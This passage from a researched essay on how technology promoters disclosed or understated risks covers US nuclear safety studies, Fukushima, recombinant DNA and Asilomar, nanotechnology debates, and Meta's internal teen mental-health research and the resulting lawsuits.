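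The finished calculations surprised him. The draft, published in August 1974, estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 17,000 per reactor-year. With 100 reactors, that would mean one core melt about every 170 years, compared with one every 10,000 years if the chance were one in a million. The most likely causes were small leaks, human mistakes and single faults that disabled several safety systems at once, rather than the large pipe breaks that the AEC's rules concentrated on.

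The AEC had wanted this study for publicity, but it published a figure that contradicted what its own experts had long assumed. Publishing was easier than in 1965 because Rasmussen's team also concluded that most meltdowns would do limited harm outside the plant. Muntzing reported in *Review of the Reactor Safety Study* that the AEC's regulatory staff substantially agreed that the overall risk was "very low".

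### Rejected, then partly vindicated

The study's summary compared reactor accidents with plane crashes and other dangers. Airlines had long accident records, but Rasmussen's figures relied on assumptions and patchy data, so the comparison made the nuclear estimate look much more certain than it was.

The NRC appointed a panel under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In *Nuclear Reactors*, a television broadcast of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis said the panel had no reason to think Rasmussen's group had overstated or understated the risk, but was sure the group had "greatly understated the uncertainty". A consultants' report, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety*, concluded that the risk estimate was probably 12 times too high and the error range 13 times too narrow.

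On 18 January 1979 the NRC announced that it did not regard the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. Its instructions to staff still recommended risk assessment for tasks such as evaluating new designs and deciding which safety problems to inspect first.

Ten weeks later, on 28 March, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and cooling water escaped. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency water, and about half the core melted. The containment held, and little radioactivity reached the public. Rasmussen's team had warned about this kind of accident, a small leak made worse by human error, and the NRC began applying its lessons.

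The accident supported the team's account of how reactors fail more than it supported their estimate of how likely a core melt was. If the chance was 1 in 17,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a core melt in 500 reactor-years was only about 3 per cent, and American commercial reactors had not run for much longer than that in total. Either the country was unlucky or the chance was higher than the team had calculated.

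### Trust, cost and the end of the AEC

Congress abolished the AEC in October 1974, before the accident at Three Mile Island, and gave the job of regulating reactors to the NRC, which had no duty to promote them. It did so partly because people distrusted the AEC. A federal court had rebuked the agency in 1971 for neglecting environmental dangers, and the cooling hearings had made it look more committed to promoting reactors than to safety. But the White House and members of Congress also wanted to combine the government's energy programmes in one agency, a plan that would have threatened the AEC even if people had trusted it.

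Public support for nuclear power eroded throughout the 1970s, according to Wellock. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, which discusses his later book, the public loved nuclear power in the 1960s, grew suspicious in the early 1970s and was hostile by the 1980s. If that timing is right, suspicion began before the AEC released the hidden update, so the release may have deepened it but cannot have started it.

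The industry also shrank for reasons other than distrust. Even Ford's book lists breakdowns, cost overruns, cancelled projects and public scepticism. Utilities were already cancelling reactors in the mid-1970s, as construction costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected. These causes affected each other, since opponents who distrusted the AEC could delay a plant and make it more expensive. Nobody can therefore say exactly how much of the decline the AEC's secrecy caused.

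### Japan's safety myth

Japanese officials and power companies went further than the AEC had in 1965, assuring towns near nuclear plants that a severe accident would not happen. Critics called this assurance the "safety myth". Unlike a company that has said the risk is small, one that has promised complete safety can't announce a major improvement without seeming to admit that its promise was false.

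In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami led to three meltdowns at the Tokyo Electric Power Company's Fukushima Daiichi plant. The company acknowledged in a 2012 presentation that, before the accident, it had feared lawsuits and public alarm if it admitted that its plants needed new safety measures. The myth that its plants were already safe therefore misled the neighbours and gave the company a reason not to make the plants safer.

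In 2002 the Japanese government revealed that TEPCO had falsified inspection records for years and concealed cracks in reactor parts. The company's president resigned, and by April 2003 it had shut all 17 of its reactors for checks. The falsified records are proof that TEPCO employees hid known defects, but they aren't evidence of what the company's leaders believed about tsunamis.

The Japanese parliament's inquiry came closer to that question. In July 2012 it called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, regulators and TEPCO. It found that the company and its regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electrical power. It also found that TEPCO had resisted new safety rules partly because it feared they would weaken its position in lawsuits. TEPCO might admit to such a fear to repair its reputation, but the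 inquiry had no such motive for reporting it.

By May 2012 every reactor in Japan had shut down, mostly for routine inspections. The government struggled to persuade local communities, which remembered earlier assurances of safety, to accept new ones and let the reactors restart.

### Whether the public feared too much

Supporters of nuclear power have long argued that people fear radiation far more than the evidence justifies. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr compared the risks and benefits of many technologies and calculated that nuclear power was safer than almost any other. He blamed overcautious experts for producing "nuclear hypochondriacs". Later researchers found that people's judgements of risk also depend on whether they trust the experts, a factor Starr's comparison left out.

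Fukushima gave this argument some support. Nobody died there of acute radiation sickness, but dozens of hospital patients and elderly people died during or soon after a hurried evacuation. Exaggerated fear of radiation can kill, so a promoter who worries about panic is not necessarily making an excuse.

But the AEC and TEPCO also withheld information from people who were unlikely to panic. The AEC misled a campaigner who asked a precise question. Fear of litigation and public alarm discouraged TEPCO from taking safety measures that might have prevented the evacuation.

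### Grades

| Question | Damage from an accident, US, 1965 | Chance of an accident, US, 1965 | Severe accidents, Japan, before 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge or suspicion | Documented | Not shown | Inferred |
| Public statement | Documented | Documented | Inferred |
| Fear of backlash | Documented | Inferred | Inferred |

The AEC strategically understated the damage a reactor accident could do. Its commissioners knew the Brookhaven results, feared that publishing them would slow the industry's growth, and let Palfrey deny that a report existed. The grade for the chance of an accident is "not shown" because no record shows that the commissioners privately thought an accident more likely than they said, and they had no estimate they trusted.

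The evidence on Japan is weaker because most of it comes from after the accident. TEPCO's admission that it had feared disclosing its tsunami studies implies that someone who could influence disclosure knew about the studies. It does not identify that person or show that they were also reassuring the public.

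## Recombinant DNA and nanotechnology, 1974 to 2010

In July 1974, eleven American biologists published a warning about their own experiments before anyone had evidence of harm, whereas the Atomic Energy Commission had withheld its 1965 accident study.

Biologists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA cut from different organisms. A bacterium that takes up the new molecule copies it whenever the cell divides, and may also make the proteins that the added genes encode.

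### A warning before any harm

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to combine bacterial genes with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory telephoned him to object. Most laboratories used the bacterium *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut, and Pollack feared that it might carry tumour genes there. Berg consulted other scientists and postponed the work. Fredrickson (1991) gives the fullest account, in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. He directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH) when it wrote the rules for this research, so he had a stake in how they turned out.

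By 1973 scientists could join almost any two pieces of DNA. Scientists at a summer conference voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the danger, and the academy asked Berg to do so. Paul Marks, who chaired the academy's medical division, wrote that he was equally concerned about the hazards and about "unreasonably gloomy predictions" of them.

In the open letter *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria, which might spread cancer genes. They wrote that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that following their request might mean some worthwhile experiments never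 happened.

The signers were speaking against their own interest, because they were asking to stop work in their own field. They included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had carried out the first cloning experiment, and James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA. Everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

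### Asilomar

In February 1975 about 150 molecular biologists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to resume the paused experiments. One working group proposed detailed restrictions. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate, worried that they would harden into legislation, and Watson called for an end to the moratorium he had helped to start. Sydney Brenner, a British biologist, asked whether anyone believed the work could be done with "absolutely no hazard".

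On the third evening a law professor, Roger Dworkin, described how courts might hold the scientists liable for an accident. He suggested that the secretary of labor might even get the final say over their research. Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined to show they could finish what they had begun. Fear of lawsuits helped push the scientists at Asilomar towards agreeing on rules, whereas it had discouraged TEPCO from making its plants safer.

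The principle they agreed on was to match the precautions to the estimated risk. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out four levels of containment:

| Level | Expected danger | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Minimal, and possible to assess accurately | Laboratory coats; no eating, drinking or smoking |
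| Low | New organisms, but unlikely to cause more disease or behave differently in nature | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth; restricted access |
| Moderate | A significant chance of disease or ecological disruption | Gloves, air pressure that keeps organisms in, and weakened bacteria |
| High | Possibly severe disease or disruption | Airlocks, showers on leaving, incinerated exhaust air, and bacteria tested to confirm that they cannot spread |

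Brenner was especially enthusiastic about using weakened bacteria. A strain that cannot survive outside the laboratory gives some protection even if someone spills it. The scientists put off the most dangerous experiments, including those with toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

Berg and colleagues wrote that few, if any, participants thought the technique was free of risk, but that many of the hazards might be smaller than they suspected. The organisers had asked speakers to play down the benefits. Only four or five people voted against the statement, including Watson, Lederberg and Cohen. In July 1976 the NIH issued its own, more detailed guidelines. For some experiments it required bacteria so weak that only one in 100 million would be expected to survive outside the laboratory.

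### Cambridge and Congress

The new rules made the research easier to notice, because scientists now had to ask their universities for special laboratories. When Harvard planned one in Cambridge, Massachusetts, some of its own biologists objected. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who loathed Harvard, called a public hearing for 23 June 1976. According to Cambridge Day, he warned of "something that could crawl out of the laboratory, such as a Frankenstein". The transcript, MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), also records his reasonable demand that Harvard's scientists "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning their abbreviations, because most people in the room were laypeople.

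The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* recounts that in July the city council imposed a three-month moratorium on the research, which it later extended. A citizens' review board then recommended letting the work go ahead with safeguards, and in February 1977 the council voted unanimously for an ordinance that did so. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reports that even Vellucci voted for it.

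Members of Congress drafted bills to regulate the research, and Harvard lobbied for federal standards that would override local ones, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*. According to the National Library of Medicine, none of the federal, state or local controls proposed to contain the threat became law. The Cambridge ordinance is an exception. The NIH had another means of enforcement, since it paid for most of the research and could withdraw the money.

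### Watson's regret

Watson later called the moratorium "a silly emotional response" of which scientists should be ashamed, according to the magazine Distillations. It also reports that by 1977 the controversy had left Berg with hardly any time for research. In a passage reproduced by the quotation site Quotewise, Watson argued that recombinant DNA might be the safest revolutionary technology ever developed. He knew of no illness that a genetically altered organism had caused. He concluded that scientists should never postpone experiments with clear benefits because of dangers that nobody can quantify.

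He was right that the feared epidemics did not come. Scientists at a 1977 conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* was unlikely to turn into a dangerous gut microbe. The NIH substantially relaxed its rules from the end of 1978. The good safety record continued after that, so strict containment probably cannot explain it.

But nobody knew this in 1974. Watson's moral would also have supported the makers of leaded gasoline in 1925, when the benefits were clear but nobody could yet measure the harm to the public. The case for a pause depends on how much is lost by waiting to learn more, and the first recombinant DNA pause lasted only seven months.

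The alarm also did no lasting damage to the field. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) describes Asilomar as an example of scientists acting responsibly. GBH's *Fifty years later Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026) credits the hearings with helping Cambridge become the world's centre of biotechnology research. Clear local rules may have reassured companies, though a city with both Harvard and MIT would have attracted them anyway.

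### The people Asilomar left out

Berg had chosen the guests, nearly all of them experts in molecular biology. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they published nothing until the end. During the conference, the activist group Science for the People circulated a letter calling for public participation and a longer moratorium. Although geneticists and molecular biologists had written the letter, the conference did not formally discuss it.

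The group also objected, in Science for the People's *Dealing With Experts*, that the experts were arguing about laboratory accidents when the gravest threat probably lay in the technology's eventual uses. The conference statement supports this criticism. It mentions serious problems that might arise in industry, medicine and agriculture, but its detailed rules are about containment.

The biologists were therefore candid about one kind of harm, the kind they were best placed to control. There is no sign that they privately thought the other harms worse than they said, so this wasn't strategic understatement. But promoters who choose which risk to disclose also influence which risks other people discuss. Britain's advisory committee on the research included trade union representatives of laboratory workers, who would have been among the first people hurt by an accident.

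### Drexler, Smalley and the frightened children

Nanotechnology is engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, Eric Drexler predicted "assemblers", machines that would build almost anything by positioning molecules precisely. Some would also copy themselves, and he warned that these could threaten life on Earth. Bill Joy, a well-known computer scientist, repeated the warning in 2000. Two years later Michael Crichton published *Prey*, a novel about swarms of tiny robots that hunt people.

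Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist at Rice University, was a leading advocate of public funding for nanotechnology. He said molecular assemblers were impossible, and he and Drexler argued about this in print in December 2003. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced the exchange.

Smalley first objected that a machine would need many "fingers" to control all the atoms in a chemical reaction, and that these would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go. Drexler replied that his machines had no such fingers. They would bring whole molecules together to react, as enzymes do in living cells. Smalley then pointed out that the enzymes we know work in water and cannot make steel or silicon crystals. Drexler said his factories would contain no enzymes, only conveyors and positioning devices. Smalley rejected this answer, saying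 that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction.

Smalley ended by describing 30 prize essays he had read, in which Houston schoolchildren explained why they were "nanogeeks". Nearly half assumed that self-replicating robots were possible, and most were deeply worried about them. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler. He promised that there would be "no such monster", though he acknowledged that the future held real risks.

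Smalley did fear that the field would lose public support. Drexler quotes him as saying that a "fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" should not scare people away from it. But Smalley also gave detailed chemical reasons for his view, and nobody has produced a private statement of his treating assemblers as a serious danger. Drexler warned that false reassurance would put Smalley's colleagues at risk of "a destructive backlash". Drexler's own warnings also served a cause, since he argued that the danger made vigorous American research essential and called failure to develop the technology "unilateral disarmament".

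### From "wow" to "yuck"

Other nanotechnologists worried less about robots than about a public backlash like the one against genetically modified (GM) crops. Vicki Colvin, who ran a research centre at Rice University, told a U.S. House hearing in April 2003 that the GM industry had gone from "wow" to "yuck" to "bankrupt". She blamed the industry's failure to produce and share safety information. She said a backlash could hurt nanotechnology too, even if the feared harms never appeared.

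She proposed candour as the remedy. Sunscreens already contained tiny ceramic particles, and on whether this was a cause for concern, she said, "No one knows." She guessed that less than 1 per cent of nearly $1 billion in federal nanotechnology money went to studying its effects on society and the environment, and asked for up to 5 per cent. Her statement was partly against her interest, because she was telling the people who funded her field that it had neglected safety, but her centre did such studies and might have received some of the money.

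In *Folk Theories of Nanotechnologists* (2006), Arie Rip, a Dutch scholar of science and technology, questioned the lesson that she and others had drawn from GM crops. He called it a folk theory, meaning a generalisation that people act on without checking it systematically. According to the blog post *Nanophobia-phobia* (2006), he pointed out that genetic engineering had faced critical debate from the beginning. The Cambridge hearings support this, so there was no long period of public enthusiasm that candour could have preserved.

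Rip called the insiders' exaggerated fear of public fear "nanophobia-phobia". The physicist Richard Jones writes in *Quaint folk notions of nanotechnologists* that many of them dreaded a film of *Prey*. Yet among the few people who had read the book, more came away interested in nanotechnology and positive about it. In 1982 Rip had found that chemists also overestimated the public's hostility to their field.

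Surveys supported him. In a 2004 telephone survey of more than 700 American adults, described in *How the Public Makes Sense of Nanotechnology* (2005), most knew little about nanotechnology but felt positive about it. In *Scientists worry about some risks more than the public* (2007), Scheufele, Corley and colleagues compared the views of 1,015 American adults with those of 363 leading nanotechnology researchers. The public worried more about lost privacy, lost jobs and self-replicating robots, while the researchers worried more about pollution and new health problems, the dangers Colvin had raised. Scheufele and colleagues suggested that scientists might have to explain why people should be more concerned about some risks.

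These surveys could not rule out a later backlash, because people who knew little about the technology had had little chance to be frightened by it. A study published by the Pew Charitable Trusts gives some idea of how people reacted once they had learned more. After group discussions, half the participants felt positive and 32 per cent were neutral, but 55 per cent wanted mandatory government controls, so some who liked the technology still distrusted voluntary standards.

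Some sellers instead stopped mentioning nanotechnology. In November 2006 an environmental group pressed the US government to regulate products containing silver nanoparticles. Scheufele and colleagues report that Amazon and the retailer Sharper Image responded by removing the word "nanotechnology" from their descriptions of such products. Ethyl had similarly kept the word "lead" out of its advertising, although its owners knew far more about lead than anyone in 2006 knew about silver nanoparticles.

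### What the two cases say about the cost of candour

The biologists' candour delayed experiments, required expensive laboratories and brought years of political argument, but it did not lead to a lasting ban or stop the industry from growing. In nanotechnology, Colvin admitted ignorance before Congress and public opinion was still favourable four years later, but few members of the public can have heard her.

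Neither case shows how candour about a risk can hurt a technology's developers when the danger is real. If a laboratory bacterium had started an epidemic, lawyers could have used the 1974 letter as proof that its signers had foreseen the harm. The biologists also had no product on sale, whereas a cigarette company that published its chemists' findings in 1961 would have given millions of customers a reason to stop buying.

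No one can know how the public would have treated the biologists if they had kept quiet in the 1970s, either. Pollack or the Harvard dissenters might have raised the alarm anyway, and the silence would then have looked like concealment. Experiments can test more directly whether candour earns trust.

### Grades

| Question | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Self-replicating machines, 2003 | Nanoparticles, 2003–07 |
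|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge or suspicion | Documented | Not shown | Documented |
| Public statement | Documented | Documented | Documented |
| Fear of backlash as a reason to say less | Not shown | Documented | Not shown |

The grades for recombinant DNA apply to the organisers of the moratorium, and those for nanoparticles to researchers such as Colvin. Both groups suspected harm and said so. Colvin feared a backlash, but she took that as a reason to say more. The retailers' silence suggests they feared regulation, but not that they believed the particles were dangerous.

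The middle column covers Smalley, who openly sought to calm the public. But without evidence that he privately believed in the danger, his reassurance counts as sincere, even if his chemistry was wrong.

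## Social media, 2012 to 2026

Facebook bought the photo-sharing app Instagram in 2012, the year its own site passed a billion monthly users. Unlike the biologists who warned about recombinant DNA, Facebook had a large share of the world's teenagers using its products before anyone knew much about the effects on them. The company, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, could study those effects better than outsiders because it held the data and could change the product. It hired social scientists to do so, and their leaked and subpoenaed work is now the main evidence of what the company privately believed.

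### What girls told Instagram's researchers

In September 2021 The Wall Street Journal published findings from documents that Frances Haugen had copied before leaving her job as a product manager at Facebook. One slide from 2019 read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." A presentation from March 2020 gave the figure as 32 per cent. Both figures referred to girls who already felt bad about their bodies, a qualification that much of the later coverage omitted.

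The 2019 research combined a survey of about 2,500 American and British teenagers with detailed interviews and group discussions with 40. The survey asked teenagers who had recently had a particular problem whether Instagram made it better, made it worse or had no effect. This method records what teenagers believe causes their feelings. A girl may blame Instagram for unhappiness that started at school, or fail to notice that the app is making her feel worse.

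Facebook replied that the newspaper had misrepresented the research. One slide covered 12 problems, including loneliness and anxiety. For all of them except body image, more of the girls who had the problem said Instagram helped than said it hurt. The company then published two of the presentations with its own critical notes. It had earlier told senators that it kept such research confidential to encourage frank discussion among its staff.

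That is a reasonable policy for early product research, but the Journal reported that senior executives had reviewed these findings and that a 2020 presentation to the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had cited them.

### Project Mercury

In 2020 Meta's researchers and the survey firm Nielsen studied the effects of quitting Facebook, in a project code-named Mercury. Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade publication, describes the study based on a court filing by lawyers for American school districts that are suing Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap. People who gave up Facebook for a week reported that they felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and compared themselves with others less. Meta called off further work and did not publish the result.

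A test of this kind can be better evidence than a survey, because researchers change something and measure the result instead of asking people what they think the effect is. But participants know they have stopped using Facebook, and those who expect to feel better without it may report feeling better for that reason alone. Researchers cannot use a placebo to rule this out.

Meta says the study ended because of this weakness. Its spokesman Andy Stone, quoted by LegalReader, called Mercury a pilot meant to test whether the researchers could overcome such expectation effects. "Unfortunately, they did not," he said. According to the filing, Meta had declared internally that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the findings. The two explanations are compatible, since bad press could lead people to expect to feel better after quitting.

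Some of the staff disagreed. "The Nielsen study does show causal impact on social comparison," an unnamed researcher wrote. Another employee worried that keeping quiet would be like the tobacco industry "knowing cigs were bad and then keeping that info to themselves". Haugen made the same comparison in her Senate testimony in October 2021. The messages show that some employees believed the result and thought it wrong to withhold it, but not whether the people who stopped the study agreed.

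Outsiders could not settle the dispute when the filing appeared in November 2025, because the underlying documents were still secret. Stone said the lawyers relied on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions". Publishing the pilot with an explanation of its flaws would have let other scientists judge the result and the objection to it.

### Private findings and public statements

| Inside the company | In public |
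|---|---|
| 2019–20: Research finds that Instagram makes body image worse for about a third of girls who already feel bad about their bodies | March 2021: Zuckerberg tells a House hearing that using social apps to connect with people "can have positive mental health benefits" |
| 2019–20: The same research reaches senior executives | May 2021: Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, tells reporters that its effect on teenagers' well-being is probably "quite small" |
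| 2020: People who leave Facebook for a week report less depression and anxiety | According to the school districts' filing, Meta tells Congress it cannot quantify whether its products harm teenage girls |
| 2021: Zuckerberg writes in a text message that he wouldn't call child safety his top concern, and mentions building the metaverse | October 2021: Zuckerberg writes that it is "just not true" that the company puts profit before safety |

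Zuckerberg's statement to the House was true. Talking to friends online can cheer people up, and some teenagers had said so in his own company's surveys. But he was paltering, because he was answering questions about children's mental health and left out the problem his researchers had singled out. Mosseri's "quite small" is easier to defend, since an average effect can be small even if the app seriously harms some users.

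The answer to Congress about teenage girls may also have been literally true, because having users leave Facebook for a week does not show how Instagram affects a 14-year-old. But a member of Congress would still have wanted to know that the company had run an experiment on its users' mental health and stopped after an unwelcome result.

The last pair of statements is the weakest evidence. Zuckerberg's text message is about his own attention, and he could have delegated child safety without believing that the company neglected it. But the filing also alleges that he rejected or ignored requests for more child safety funding from Nick Clegg, then his head of global policy. Meta disputes the filing's account of its safety efforts.

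In January 2024 Zuckerberg told the Senate that the existing science had not shown that social media causes worse mental health in young people. Many independent researchers would have agreed with him.

### How large the harm is

Teenage depression and anxiety rose in the United States during the 2010s, as smartphones and social media spread. Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist at New York University, argues in his 2024 book *The Anxious Generation* that this technology was a major cause. His critics reply that two trends can rise together for unrelated reasons, and that unhappiness may lead teenagers to use their phones more.

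In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in their well-being. That suggests a weak link on average, but their measure included television and computers as well as social media, and an average over all teenagers could hide a large effect on a vulnerable minority.

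Experiments can test whether social media affects well-being. Before the 2018 American elections, Hunt Allcott and three other economists paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks. Their well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The participants were adults, and they knew they had quit.

An experiment on individuals may also miss effects on a whole group. A girl who quits Instagram by herself may lose touch with classmates who stay, but she would lose much less if they all quit together. Luca Braghieri and two colleagues avoided this problem by comparing American colleges according to when Facebook reached them, between 2004 and 2006. They found that students' mental health worsened after it arrived. This is some of the best evidence of harm, but it concerns college students and a version of Facebook that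 no longer exists.

Social media therefore plausibly harms some teenagers, but the size of the harm and the number affected remain in dispute. The philosopher of science Cailin O'Connor, a sharp critic of Meta, accepts that it is hard to prove that social media causes harm. In *It's now official, tech is the new tobacco*, O'Connor (2026) argues that this difficulty is why companies have so much to gain by influencing the research. By the early 1960s cigarette makers were denying a conclusion that their own chemists accepted, whereas Meta could cite a real disagreement among scientists. If the documents are accurate, Meta's fault was to hold back evidence that might have helped resolve that disagreement.

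### Lawyers and researchers

The 2021 leak gave Meta a reason to be more careful about what its researchers wrote down. According to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*, a senior data analyst told a Tennessee jury in August 2026 that the company should not publish its user research. He said he had seen during the leak that it would be "misinterpreted and misrepresented". He had some grounds for this, because journalists often repeated the "one in three" figure without its qualification. But secrecy had helped cause the problem, since readers first saw the research in a leak, without the methods or the favourable results.

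In September 2025, current and former Meta employees told Congress that after the leak, company lawyers had begun to screen, edit and sometimes veto research on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta denied suppressing research and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022.

Documents released in October 2026 describe a similar dispute over Facebook and Instagram. O'Connor (2026), in *What is design bias in science, and why is Meta doing it?*, quotes employees who complained that lawyers were trying to "block or redesign" a study of young people's social and emotional trends that Meta was running with the University of Chicago. The researchers asked whether the lawyers would approve the survey if it contained only questions about positive outcomes, and whether it was right that they would not approve "a longitudinal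 study of any kind".

A longitudinal study follows the same people over time, so it can show whether heavy use comes before or after unhappiness. A survey with questions only about benefits cannot find harm. These restrictions would have left the company without the evidence most likely to establish whether its products were dangerous. O'Connor gives no date for the exchange, so readers cannot tell from it whether the 2021 leak made the lawyers more cautious. Project Mercury had ended before the leak.

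Mosseri's testimony in Oakland, California, suggests that legal caution can also keep information from executives. The states suing Meta revealed that Instagram's lawyers had removed data from a presentation on teenage safety before he saw it, to reduce his "litigation exposure risk". "This is all news to me," he said, according to Law360's *'News To Me'*. If lawyers filter what an executive sees, he can sincerely reassure the public while his company holds data that would have changed his mind. The responsibility would then lie with whoever kept him uninformed.

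Much of this material came out slowly because Meta claimed attorney-client privilege, the rule that protects confidential communications with lawyers. The plaintiffs' lawyers accused Meta of a "culture of privilege abuse" and pointed to Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", the abbreviation used to log withheld documents. Law360's *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told* reports that a federal judge ordered the company to review its privilege claims on 300 documents.

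Meta may also have had a commercial motive, apart from fear of lawsuits. At the Oakland trial, a former data scientist testified that Meta had rejected a proposal to turn on Instagram's break reminder for teenagers by default because of its effect on core business measures. The headline of Stanciuc (2026), *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in*, indicates how few teenagers used the feature when they had to turn it on themselves. A company that wants people to keep scrolling has reason to reject such a reminder even if no journalist or lawyer ever hears of it.

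### The plan against Haidt

The October documents also show that Meta set a goal to "get the academic community to disavow" Haidt, as Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* reports. One executive hoped that "Gellman", presumably the Columbia statistician Andrew Gelman, would write "a take-down piece".

Gelman says nobody from Meta ever contacted him about Haidt. Candice Odgers, a psychologist who has criticised Haidt's book, says Meta never approached her to shape her public views on the subject. Heer (*Meta Executives Met to 'Get the Academic Community to Disavow' Jonathan Haidt*, 2026) quotes both denials and reports finding no direct reference to Odgers in the released notes. boyd (*No one paid me to disagree with Jonathan Haidt*, 2026) complains that scholars who reached their doubts independently now have to defend their honesty.

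Meta was planning to create doubt, but these scholars were already doubtful, as were the scientists John Hill sought out for the cigarette companies. A company's wish to promote an argument doesn't make the argument wrong, but the promotion makes it harder for the public to tell how many experts agree with it. The plan has damaged the reputations of people who say they took no part in it.

### What the juries decided

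By December 2026 juries had reached verdicts in two of the five main trials. In the other three, Meta settled.

| Trial | What the plaintiffs asked the jury to find | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| New Mexico | Meta knowingly harmed children's mental health and concealed what it knew about sexual exploitation on its platforms | Verdict for the state, 24 March 2026 |
| Los Angeles, first case | Meta and YouTube designed their platforms to hook young users and harmed the plaintiff | Verdict for the plaintiff, 25 March 2026 |
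| Tennessee | Meta concealed harm to teenagers' mental health | Settlement, August 2026 |
| Oakland, four of 29 states | Meta designed addictive features, hid this from the public and collected data on children under 13 without their parents' consent | Settlement, 26 August 2026 |
| Los Angeles, second case | Meta and Snap designed addictive platforms that contributed to two teenagers' mental health problems | Settlements during jury selection, October and November 2026 |

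The New Mexico verdict bears most directly on the private-public gap. ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026) reports that the jury found thousands of violations and set a penalty of $375 million, less than a fifth of what the state wanted. Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids* describes the verdict as a finding that Meta hid the full scope of the mental health harms its apps caused. In August the judge ordered the company to pay a further $567 million and to limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month. Meta disagreed with the verdict and said it would appeal.

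*'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026), from the left-leaning news site Common Dreams, reports that the Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube had harmed one young user. A jury can reach such a conclusion from one person's history without deciding how much social media affects teenagers in general, so the finding does little to settle the scientific dispute.

In August 2026 an appeals court let more than 3,000 further lawsuits proceed. Mion (2026), in *Meta, other companies must face thousands of lawsuits*, reports that the court rejected the companies' defence under Section 230, an American law that protects internet firms from liability for what their users post. The plaintiffs complained about the platforms' design, such as features that keep people scrolling, as well as their content.

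Tennessee's lawyers told a jury that Meta's employees had seen the harm in their own research but that a public "warning never came" (Law360, *Meta Left Users In Dark About Danger, Tenn. AG Tells Jury*). Meta called the executive in charge of Instagram's algorithm, who testified that protecting children also protected profits. The company then settled before the jury reached a verdict.

The Oakland trial lasted about a week. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the deal resolved claims by 47 states and spared Zuckerberg from testifying. Meta agreed to cap children's daily time on its apps and to stop sending them notifications during school hours. Virginia's attorney general said the company had "intentionally deceived the public", but that remained an allegation. Meta had estimated that penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, although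 legal experts thought that unlikely or impossible. A company at risk of large penalties might settle even if it expected to win.

Reuters' *Meta, Snap Face Major US Legal Test* (2026) described the next Los Angeles case as only the second trial brought by individual plaintiffs. Meta settled during jury selection. Snap then settled on 2 November, according to CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial*. In July, another teenager, from Florida, had dropped his case against Meta days before trial, after the other companies settled with him.

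### Distrust without departure

Trust in Facebook had fallen sharply before the public read the company's research on teenagers. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, found in 2017 that 79 per cent of American users thought Facebook was committed to protecting their privacy. That fell to about 27 per cent in 2018, after news that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of users. In a CNN poll in November 2021, weeks after Haugen's testimony, 76 per cent of American adults said Facebook made society worse. The CNN and Ponemon questions differed, so the results don't form a trend.

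In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of American teenagers who said social media had a mostly negative effect on people their age rose from 32 per cent in 2022 to 48 per cent in 2024. Only 14 per cent said in 2024 that it had a mostly negative effect on them personally. The share who used Instagram hardly changed over the same period, at about six in ten.

The number of people worldwide who used at least one of Meta's apps on a typical day grew from 2.8 billion at the end of 2021 to more than 3.5 billion in late 2025. People who distrust a social network may stay because their friends are there, so a user count is a poor measure of trust. Much of the growth also came from countries that the American polls did not cover.

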